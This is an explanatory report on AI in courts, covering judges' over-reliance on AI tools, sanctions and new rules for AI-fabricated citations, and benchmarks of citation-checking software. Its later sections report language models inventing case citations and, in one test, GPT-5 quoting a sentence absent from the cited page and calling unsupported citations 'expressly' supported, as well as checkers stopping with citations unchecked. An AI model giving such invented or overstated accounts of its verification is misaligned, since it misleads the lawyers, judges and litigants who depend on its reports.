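Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excluded research on tools that write documents, so its conclusion shouldn't be applied to draft rulings. A bail judge can form a view of the case and then compare it with a score from 1 to 6. A draft ruling already contains a version of the facts, reasons and a conclusion, which leaves the judge less room to form an independent view. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that fluent, human-like text encourages lawyers and judges to rely on it too much. The argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

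A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Wu (2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, gives court filings to an AI tool and reviews the case timeline it produces. His clerks would need 30 minutes to an hour to make one. If the tool omitted an important event, the timeline could still look complete, and he might notice the gap only if he knew the filings well.

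But written reasons can make advice easier to check, particularly if they point to evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 66 law students in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. Staff at the Los Angeles court that helped design the AI tool receive up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and the court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each.

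The students reviewed real debt cases against seven legal requirements. All had a checklist, the case files and a limit of 10 minutes per case. The only difference was that some also saw a recommendation on each requirement from a program based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each recommendation came with a short explanation and quotations that the program had matched to the original documents. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others. The table shows how often students and the program were right on three of the requirements.

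| Requirement | Students alone | Program alone | Students with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditor proved the last payment date and sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Creditor proved the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Amount requested does not exceed the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The experiment also measured over-reliance directly, by looking at the items where the program's recommendation was wrong. Students who saw these recommendations caught most of the mistakes, but students working without the program judged more of the same items correctly. Some students therefore accepted a wrong answer that they would probably have avoided on their own. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

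This is encouraging evidence for a tool that answers factual questions and shows its sources. The evidence about serious mistakes is weaker because few of the cases had them. For example, only six had a defect in the proof of who owned the debt, and both groups of students missed half of these. Court staff are more experienced than the students but have less than half as much time, and a rushed reviewer may accept more wrong answers. A quotation can also settle the date of a payment more easily than the credibility of a witness.

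The form of an AI's explanation seems to affect how much people rely on its advice. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations that let them check the evidence reduced this tendency. They also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries made them neither faster nor better. The summaries were only one sentence long, so more detailed ones might be both more useful and riskier.

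The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to groups with or without JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani cases and statutes. In districts where about a fifth of judges had the tool and training, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases than they otherwise would have.

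That estimate looks high. If those judges accounted for the whole increase, each would have resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet trained judges sent just over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, or about one prompt for every five cases at the average rate judges reported. Some of the increase may therefore have had another cause.

Mehmood and colleagues also looked for signs of over-reliance in the chat logs. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the chatbot to do more substantial work: assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. These requests are a warning sign, but they don't show whether the judges checked the answers before using them.

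Appeals didn't rise along with the number of resolved cases, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers had court records for only one year after the chatbot was introduced, and it will take several more years to find out how often higher courts reverse the decisions. People may also accept a wrong ruling because they can't afford to appeal or don't recognise the mistake.

The researchers had a language model compare rulings written before and after the experiment began. It rated the later ruling better for 59% of judges with JudgeGPT and training, compared with 42% of judges without JudgeGPT. The combined verdicts of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's about 71% of the time. The comparison covered legal reasoning as well as clarity, but it didn't test whether judges had caught false statements from JudgeGPT, so over-reliance in draft rulings remains largely unmeasured.

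### Does a human decision-maker make an AI tool safe?

Courts often defend AI tools by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. Ben Green, who co-authored the prediction experiment, criticised this kind of defence in a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

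A more recent experiment supports his concern about appearances. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn that token oversight can make a bad process look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". Public confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether a judge is checking the tool.

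The evidence on human oversight of AI is less bleak than Green suggests. The Dane County judge did not follow many of the tool's unnecessary bail recommendations, and the law students caught most of the program's mistakes. But most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made matters worse when they intervened. Human review seems to work better when the reviewer knows something relevant that the tool doesn't, or can quickly check its answer against the evidence.

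One objection to Green's proposal is that demanding proof before a court adopts a tool could protect a human process that already makes serious mistakes. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments granted by the Los Angeles court and found that the court should have refused 4% outright and awarded less in another 10%. A cautious court that rejected their program would keep making those mistakes.

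The oversight still needs testing despite this objection, which is a reason to test the existing process too. A court can have staff review the same past cases with and without the tool, then compare their mistakes with those of the tool alone. If the court includes cases where the tool is known to be wrong, it can also measure how often staff accept bad advice.

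## Do court rules and sanctions prevent these errors?

Court rules already make someone responsible for every citation in a filing, and American judges have fined lawyers for AI-fabricated citations since 2023. The number of recorded cases has kept growing, but this doesn't prove the rules have failed, because nobody knows how many errors lawyers would have filed without them.

### What a signature certifies

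The main rule in American federal courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants. Anyone who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that they believe, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up has made no reasonable inquiry, wherever the citation came from.

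An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days. If the other side withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. A judge can also start the process by ordering the signer to explain the filing, and then the 21-day wait doesn't apply. Some appeals courts expect a judge who starts the process to find bad faith, which is why Judge Castel had to find it in *Mata*. In either case, the penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter similar conduct by the signer and others in a similar position.

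Judges can also impose sanctions under a federal statute and the court's inherent power. The judge in *LiveVideo*, the New York case in which a lawyer let others file under his login, relied on both in June 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Each allowed him to award legal fees because the filings had no basis and the lawyer's side had acted in bad faith.

### Supervisors and firm leaders

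Professional conduct rules also impose duties on people who did not sign the filing. Most American states base their rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), which require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep its lawyers and staff within the rules. A supervisor is also responsible for a colleague's violation if they approve it, or if they learn of it in time to limit the harm and do nothing.

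The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow those policies. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is only advice to state regulators, and each firm decides who opens the cited cases. Having an AI policy is clearly not enough to prevent these errors, since Goldberg Segalla and Sullivan & Cromwell both had one and still made them.

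California may spell out similar duties. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would revise an existing comment to make clear that managers must make reasonable efforts to set internal AI policies. A new comment would require lawyers to verify that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The second round of public consultation closed on 6 August 2026, and the changes were still proposals in October. Even if adopted, these comments would only guide interpretation of the rules and couldn't themselves be a basis for discipline.

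California's State Bar narrowed its proposed verification requirement after the first consultation. According to the ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*, the original draft required lawyers to independently verify "any output" they used in representing a client. The revised comment requires professional judgement about all uses of the technology, but explicitly requires verification only for cited authorities. This is more realistic, since few lawyers would check every line of a summary made for their own use, but it relies more on the judgement of lawyers who may trust the tool too much.

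England's High Court addressed leaders more directly in June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. The ruling covered two cases. In one, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

The judges said guidance alone was not enough. They called for practical measures from heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers work), managing partners and regulators, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether leaders had taken them. The judges could have started contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to, partly because of unanswered questions about how others had trained and supervised her. They referred her to her regulator instead.

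*Ayinde* gives managing partners a reason to act before anything goes wrong, because a judge may later ask for proof that they did. It didn't stop fabricated citations in Britain, where Matthew Lee's collection of suspected cases has kept growing. But self-represented litigants, who have no managing partner, account for most of those cases.

### Disclosure, certification or a court policy?

American states and courts have begun adding rules written with AI in mind. Some require filers to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to certify that the authorities they cite exist, whether or not they used AI.

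| Instrument | What it requires | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Signing certifies that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| Texas Rule 13 (proposed) | Signing certifies that the signer has verified the filing, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Planned for 1 October 2026, but no final approval by 6 November |
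| California SB 574 | A responsible lawyer personally verifies every citation, and lawyers disclose generative AI use to the court | Lawyers | Signed 30 September 2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Florida and California have made opposite choices about disclosure. Several of Florida's local courts had ordered filers to disclose AI use. The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), called those orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork, and it barred local courts from imposing them. Florida's courts may still educate and warn people about AI and regulate their own employees' use of it. California's statute requires lawyers across the state to disclose generative AI use "for all documents submitted to the court".

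Disclosure can help judges and opponents identify filings that may need a closer look. It becomes less useful as AI is built into ordinary research and word-processing software, because when nearly every lawyer has to disclose, disclosure no longer separates risky filings from safe ones. It also requires the people most likely to cause trouble to cooperate. Captain Compliance, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes disciplinary charges against a California lawyer accused of ignoring a court's standing order that required disclosure.

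Certification covers errors from any source, but critics object that it repeats what lawyers already promise. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the rule largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. The court dropped the proposal, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025).

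The redundancy argument is weaker against Florida's rule. A Florida signer already certified good grounds for a filing "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause about authorities has no such qualification, so a lawyer who cites a fake case violates it even if they sincerely believed the case was real. The text also does not require a judge to find bad faith before imposing a sanction. Ignorance is therefore no excuse, but a typing error in a citation is also a technical violation, and litigants must trust judges to overlook such errors.

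Florida's clause may do less to stop lawyers from citing real cases for the wrong point. *A Positive Step* (2026), a blog post on the amendment, argues that a signer could misstate a case's holding without breaking the new clause, and that Florida's separate rule on honesty to courts covers only knowing misstatements. A court could read "accurately cited" more broadly. The proposal in the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) avoids this doubt because it explicitly covers quotations and holdings. A comment adds that the rule isn't meant for disputes over how to interpret a real case. The Texas wording seems better because misdescribed cases appear in 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database.

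The Texas court planned for Rule 13 to take effect on 1 October. A list of orders from the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) shows that the court finalised changes to two other rules on 2 October, but the list includes no final approval of Rule 13 up to 6 November.

California's statute sets two standards of care. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output in general. For court papers, it bans any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". Legislators softened that clause before passing the bill unanimously. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) describes an earlier version that required the responsible attorney to personally read and verify the citations, and notes that "the attorney" became "an attorney". In a team of five lawyers, one careful checker should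 therefore be enough. That matches how firms work, but it could also let each lawyer assume that another is checking, as happened in Chicago.

The citation ban is in section 128.7 of California's procedure code, the state's counterpart to Rule 11. ComplexDiscovery expects lawyers to invoke the ban more often than any other part of the law when they ask for sanctions. Unlike Rule 11, section 128.7 gives signers 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper even when the judge raises the problem. A lawyer caught with fake cases could therefore avoid a penalty under that section by withdrawing the brief. This rewards quick correction, but it also makes not checking citations less risky.

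New York's new Part 161 requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limits, and to keep fictitious authorities out of their filings, according to The Daily Record (2026).

A court policy, by contrast, governs the court's own judges and staff. Demir notes that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address fabricated output. SB 574 requires the state's Judicial Council to publicly review its AI standard as the technology develops. Such policies could prevent an error like Judge Neals's, but they can't stop a lawyer from citing a fake case in a filing.

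### What the EU AI Act requires of courts

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of AI systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. It treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judicial authorities research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Research tools made for law firms and software that only anonymises rulings fall outside that category. A general-purpose chatbot might also fall outside it, even when a clerk uses it, because the category depends on what the maker intended.

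Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The court must also follow the maker's instructions, make sure any input data it controls is relevant, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

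These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Under that timetable, a European court that buys an AI research assistant now has a year to appoint and train its overseers.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required makers and deployers of AI systems of any risk level to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. It doesn't specify a syllabus, training hours or a test. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed shifting this duty to itself and national governments, which would only have to encourage such training.

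Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that the Act's guarantees of transparency and oversight could remain largely formal unless people have an effective way to scrutinise a tool's output. The experiments with judges and law students support that concern. A court could give a trained overseer full authority to reject the tool's answers but only four minutes per file, which may be too little time to check them.

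### From a small fine to a lost case

Fines for fabricated citations are usually modest. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) sorted the American entries in Charlotin's database as of 27 July 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 524 | 668 |
| Entries with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| of which under $100 | 10 | 2 |
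| of which $1,000 to $5,000 | 37 | 26 |
| of which over $50,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Entries with a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Langham's figures suggest a milder response than the crackdown she describes. She writes that judges' patience has "evaporated", but the share of entries with a monetary sanction fell by half from 2025 to 2026. Self-represented litigants made up about the same share in both years, so a change in who was filing doesn't explain the fall. Delay may explain part of it, since judges often decide on money months after they first discuss the false citations. But the figures don't show that a person caught in 2026 was more likely to pay than one caught in 2025.

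A judge imposing a lighter sanction may add other requirements to the fine. Rev's *Texas AI Law for Attorneys* describes a federal case in which a lawyer had to pay $2,000, take a class on AI, and give his client a copy of the sanctions order. Giving the client the order costs nothing and may be the most useful requirement, because a client who knows about the error can change lawyers or seek compensation.

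Lawyers who conceal these errors tend to face larger fines. Bloomberg Government reports that a New York judge, in an April 2025 order, put the usual range of fines at $1,500 to $5,000. That December, an Oregon court fined a lawyer $15,500 for citing fake cases and not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". Wilkins, the Louisiana lawyer who had trusted Claude to correct its own fabrications, admitted everything and paid $1,000.

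Blaming others doesn't help lawyers much either. In *McCormick v. Texakoma*, a Texas case about unwanted phone calls, the judge ordered a lawyer to appear with copies of the cases she had cited. According to the National Law Review's *HOLY SANCTIONS!*, she filed her explanation within an hour of the hearing, saying that a law clerk had drafted the brief and a paralegal had filed the wrong version. The "correct" case she supplied did not contain the quotations in her brief. In June 2026 the judge fined and publicly reprimanded her.

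In *LiveVideo*, a first penalty of $10,000 and a ban on further motions without permission did not stop the filings. Even the brief opposing the next round of sanctions contained hallucinated citations. The judge then awarded $85,056 in fees and costs and referred the lawyer to the court's grievance committee a second time.

The largest monetary sanctions often compensate opponents, as did the $59,500 in the Chicago lead-paint case. The amount depends on how many hours the opponent spent responding, so a lawyer who withdraws a bad brief at once may owe much less than one who defends it for months.

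Besides financial penalties, a lawyer may face temporary suspension. Captain Compliance reports that one California lawyer agreed to a 30-day suspension and probation over a 2025 filing that cited non-existent cases. Default judgment is rarer, and Judge Failla entered one against Feldman's client after repeated errors and concealment. In *Ayinde*, the English judges listed options ranging from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings and, in the most serious cases, referral to the police.

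### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

Some judges have concluded that light penalties don't work. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 Indiana decision that justified a heavier sanction on the grounds that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The judge could see that new cases kept appearing, but couldn't know how many lawyers had started checking their citations after reading about earlier fines.

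No study has isolated the effect of sanctions, and more lawyers use AI now than when judges first imposed them. LaRowe (2026), in *Texas Supreme Court Weighs New Rules To Tackle AI Misuse*, reports a state bar survey in which AI use among Texas lawyers had more than doubled since 2024. If the error rate per user had halved over the same period, the number of errors would have stayed about the same. But Charlotin's entries for American lawyers rose far more steeply than adoption, so adoption alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Heavier use by each lawyer and closer attention from judges probably contributed too.

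There is a little evidence on whether lawyers repeat these errors after a court names them. Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 American cases that Riana Pfefferkorn collected. Most of the others may have learned their lesson or repeated the error without getting caught. Many also had little time to repeat it, because most of the cases came from the last year of her sample.

Researchers could run a better test in Florida, where some local courts required AI disclosure until 15 June 2026 and others didn't. Since then, the same certification rule has applied to all of them. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from both groups, before and after that date, whether or not a judge had complained. If errors fell by a different amount in the courts that had required disclosure, this would suggest which of the two rules works better. The test wouldn't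 measure the effect of fines, which would require comparing courts that punish similar errors differently.

### Are the penalties too small?

Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention. Small fines might fail because a lawyer can save more by skipping checks than they lose on average in fines. In an invented example, skipping the check on a brief saves a lawyer $1,000 of time, and 2% of unchecked briefs lead to a $3,000 fine. The lawyer loses an average of $60 per unchecked brief, so the fine would have to reach $50,000 to cancel out the savings.

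One reply is that, besides paying the fine, a sanctioned lawyer may lose clients, face a disciplinary inquiry, and appear in news stories for years. Rule 11 also limits a penalty to what is needed for deterrence, so a judge can't ruin one lawyer just to make an example of them.

Many of these lawyers didn't realise they were taking a risk. Some didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, and others thought that a colleague or a program had done the checking. A bigger fine does little to deter someone who is unaware of the risk. Knowledge isn't always enough either, since the lawyer in *McCormick* said she had attended numerous courses on AI.

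For those who do calculate, more frequent detection could replace bigger fines. In the example above, a one-in-three chance of a $3,000 fine would deter them about as much as a 2% chance of a $50,000 fine. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Lawyers may respond differently, but routine checks by courts would also catch honest mistakes, which larger fines don't do.

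### Who ends up paying?

Sanctions can also reach the wrong person. The signer may be a junior lawyer whose firm gave her too many cases and no research subscription, or may receive a light penalty while the firm dismisses the person who typed the prompt. Danielle Malaty, who had put the fake case into the Chicago motion, avoided a sanction there partly because she hadn't signed it.

The case for punishing the signer is that one identifiable person then has to do the check and can't blame a clerk who has since left the firm. Under both Rule 11 and California's section 128.7, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Under *Ayinde*, the court goes further and also examines what the firm's leaders did beforehand. Holding both the signer and the leaders responsible seems fairest, because the signer is best placed to catch a particular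 error, while the leaders control workloads, training and access to databases.

Clients have the strongest complaint. Feldman's client lost its defence, and the Chicago Housing Authority lost arguments against a $24 million verdict, though neither wrote the briefs. American law traditionally holds that clients choose their lawyers and are bound by what those lawyers do. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit after the plaintiff's lawyer failed to attend a conference, and noted that the plaintiff had freely chosen him. If courts always protected the client, the opponent would suffer from the delay instead. A client can also sue the lawyer for malpractice.

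A malpractice suit is a slow and uncertain remedy. The client has to find and pay a second lawyer, then usually prove that the original case would have succeeded with competent work. Few clients can check a lawyer's citations in advance, so a penalty that falls on clients can do little to prevent errors beyond making clients more careful about whom they hire.

Some of the newer rules partly protect clients. SB 574 bars fines against a represented client whose lawyer files unverified citations, much as Rule 11 does for unfounded legal arguments. Neither protection prevents a court from striking the client's brief or ending the case. The Texas proposal comes closer to doing so, because it would require a judge to try a lesser sanction before striking a filing or dismissing a case, or explain in writing why one would not work. A court could still enter a default judgment against a client who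 had helped to deceive it, but a client who knew nothing of the deception would have a better chance of continuing the case.

### Litigants who can't reach the case law

Self-represented litigants account for most of the recorded errors, and many of the rules for lawyers have little effect on them because they have no licence to lose and no supervisor. Some can't pay a fine, which leaves dismissal as the main threat. Florida's new rule applies fully to self-represented litigants and lists dismissal as a sanction. California's citation clause mentions only lawyers, so self-represented litigants there are still under the older general duty to make a reasonable inquiry.

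Checking a citation is also harder for people without lawyers. American court decisions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues point out that no single free service has them all. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a large free collection run by a nonprofit, has gaps and doesn't show whether a later decision has overruled a case. Liu and colleagues worry that if courts keep raising sanctions without improving access, people without lawyers will stop using AI altogether and lose a tool that could help them.

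Litigants without a paid legal database can still usually check whether a cited American appeal decision exists if it was published, because free services such as Google Scholar hold most of these decisions. Many public law libraries also let visitors use a commercial database for free. Unpublished rulings are harder to check. If one doesn't turn up in a free search, the litigant can't tell whether it is fake or just missing from the collection.

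Canada has less of this problem. CanLII, a nonprofit funded by the country's law societies, gives everyone free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 Ontario tribunal decision that described checking whether AI-cited cases exist as "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge couldn't fairly expect every litigant to be able to check citations so easily.

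Yet a free database helps only people who know they need to use it, and free access hasn't kept fabricated cases out of Canadian courts. Self-represented people account for most of those on record, as in the United States. In June 2026, Charlotin's database held 173 Canadian entries, or about four per million people. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 American entries at the start of that month, or about three per million. The comparison is rough, and CanLII may raise the Canadian count by making fake cases easier for judges to spot.

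Liu and colleagues therefore also want courts to include warnings about AI and instructions for verifying citations in the help they already offer people without lawyers. The best place might be the filing form, with a link to a free database and a box next to each citation where the litigant confirms having opened the case. Nobody has shown that this works, but it would reach people before they file, while a sanctions order comes only after the other side has spent time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

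## How well can software check legal citations?

Court rules require people to check their citations, and a growing number of programs are designed to do it for them. In tests, the best programs find nearly every invented case. They more often miss real cases that are misquoted or misdescribed, and they flag many correct citations.

### What a checker does

Take the citation "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The number 767 is a pincite, the exact page that supports the point. A full check has five steps:

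1. Extract the citation from the brief, with any quotation and the claim that goes with it.
2. Look up volume 997, page 762, in a database of court decisions.
3. Match the name, in case a different decision starts on that page.
4. Find the quotation in the decision, on page 767.
5. Compare what the court decided with the claim in the brief.

Software can look up a citation and match the case name using only an index of cases. It needs the full text of the decision to check a quotation. Checking whether the decision supports the claim it is cited for also takes judgement, so many newer checkers use a language model for that step.

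CourtListener's free Citation Lookup takes the user to the cited case, one citation at a time. According to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), developers can send a whole brief through an automated version that searches more than 18 million citations. Neither version can confirm that a case supports the point it is cited for. To find out whether later courts have overturned a decision, lawyers use a citator, which usually comes with a paid research subscription. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, is building a free citator.

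A checker needs a database because language models are poor at checking citations from memory. *LegalCiteBench* tested whether models could find and correct wrong volume and page numbers without a database, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 45 out of 100. This is one reason asking a chatbot to check its own citations, as some sanctioned lawyers did, is a weak safeguard. The open web is a poor substitute for a legal database. In *CaseFacts* (2026), models labelled legal claims as supported, refuted or overruled, and they did worse with unrestricted web search than with no search because the search returned unreliable material.

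### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI can check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs dating from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of real cases that language models had written for an earlier study and checked each one by hand. Of the 4,499 citations in the full set, 1,107 contain an error.

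The researchers then ran several AI systems on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts. Each system could search CourtListener and the web, and had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows recall, the share of errors found, for three of the systems. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent program, and it ran the Opus 4.8 model in this test.

| Error | How the researchers planted it | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
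|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Made up a law report and picked random numbers | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | Changed the pincite to an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
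| Misdescribed holding | Had a language model change the meaning, or used a model's genuine mistake | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right. Without search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors. A lawyer about to file a brief might accept GPT-5's extra false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, but a clerk with hundreds of filings to screen might not.

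The scores for non-existent cases may be too high. The researchers used law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas a chatbot can easily invent a case in a real one. Judging by the percentages, the test also contained only 31 of these errors. A tool that caught all 31 could still have a true miss rate of up to 9%, at 95% confidence.

The low scores for wrong pages are less of a concern, because a wrong page mostly wastes the reader's time, while a misdescribed holding can mislead a judge. GPT-5 missed about one in six misdescribed holdings, and Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, missed more than half.

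### Why checkers miss errors and flag good citations

Many false alarms come from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find, many of them to decisions cited only by a Westlaw or Lexis number. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better systems looked for other evidence. For example, GPT-5 got no result on CourtListener for "2006 WL 644442", but a web search found a federal court document that cited it.

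Missing text and page numbers also make pincites hard to check. About a fifth of the decisions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, since official page numbers often come from commercial publishers. These gaps can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Is this Citation on Point?* gave models the text of the cited page and they still accepted many citations to the wrong page.

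Some systems stop before they finish checking. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, which accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. It used some steps to repeat failed searches. Another 30.6% of its misses came from lapses such as ending early with citations unchecked. These lapses could be more common in real work, because the typical excerpt had only two citations, while one brief in the researchers' collection had more than 1,000.

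A language model can also invent evidence that a citation is sound. *Is this Citation on Point?* describes a citation for the rule that courts must read statements in context. The cited page was about competition among Atlantic City casinos, but GPT-5 accepted the citation and, in its explanation, quoted a sentence that does not appear on that page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 similarly said that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" supported the claim, which could easily convince a busy lawyer.

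A plain text search would have caught 92% of the missed errors that involved a quotation, because the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page. It would also have flagged quotations that a lawyer had properly shortened. It therefore seems sensible to check quotations with a text search and use the language model only for questions of meaning.

### Do newer models check better?

*Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 model set-ups, including some newer than GPT-5. They caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 52% to 83% of the errors in briefs and 37% to 61% in court opinions.

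In that test, newer models improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On briefs, GPT-4o caught 79.6% of wrong pages but also flagged 50.8% of the good citations. GPT-5.4, on its high reasoning setting, caught 82% and flagged only 14.4%. With stricter instructions, every model caught more errors but also flagged more good citations. No model could realistically get a perfect score, because legal analysts who labelled a sample disagreed with the test's own answers 12% to 16% of the time.

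Demir's test of still newer models also included several "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. When none of the listed holdings was right, a decision model called Jev still chose one 30% of the time, compared with 38% for the best text-generating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also rejected every option in 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. The number of wrong citations halved when Gemini's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed. A person would then review the cases where they disagreed.

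### A brief with 50 citations, two of them false

A lawyer's brief will usually contain a much smaller share of false citations than LePhantomCite does, and this makes a checker's flags less trustworthy. Precision depends on how many false and good citations there are:

Precision = (recall × false citations) ÷ (recall × false citations + false-alarm rate × good citations)

About one citation in four in LePhantomCite is false. That share and the precision figures imply that Claude Code raised about 6 false alarms for every 100 good citations and GPT-5 about 40. The table applies those rates to a brief with 48 good citations and two false ones. It also includes two models from *Is this Citation on Point?*, using their results for wrong pages in briefs.

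| | False citations found, on average | False alarms | Precision | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 1.7 | 19 | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 3 | 29% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 6 | 22% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 3 | 29% | 71% |

In a 50-citation brief with the benchmark's error rate, about 12 citations would be false, and Claude Code would find nearly eight of them. If only two were false, its precision would drop from 76% to 29% even though the program worked just as well, because the three or so false alarms would outnumber the correct flags.

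At 20 minutes per citation, a lawyer would need nearly 17 hours to read all 50 cases. Checking only the citations GPT-5 flagged would take about seven hours but leave a 29% risk of filing a false citation. Checking only those Claude Code flagged would take about an hour and a half but leave a 61% risk.

These are rough estimates. LePhantomCite counts flagged passages, and a program can flag both a quotation and a claim from the same citation, so the lawyer might have fewer cases to check again than estimated. The estimates also depend on the kind of error, since GPT-5 would probably find both false citations if they were to non-existent cases.

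### Who uses citation checkers?

Law firms can choose from many citation-checking products. *Fighting Hallucinations*, an ABA Journal column by Black, who works for a legal software company, lists several. Clearbrief and BriefCatch RealityCheck work inside Microsoft Word. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares uploaded documents with public databases such as CourtListener. CiteSentinel starts at $19.99 per document, and CaseRead is free.

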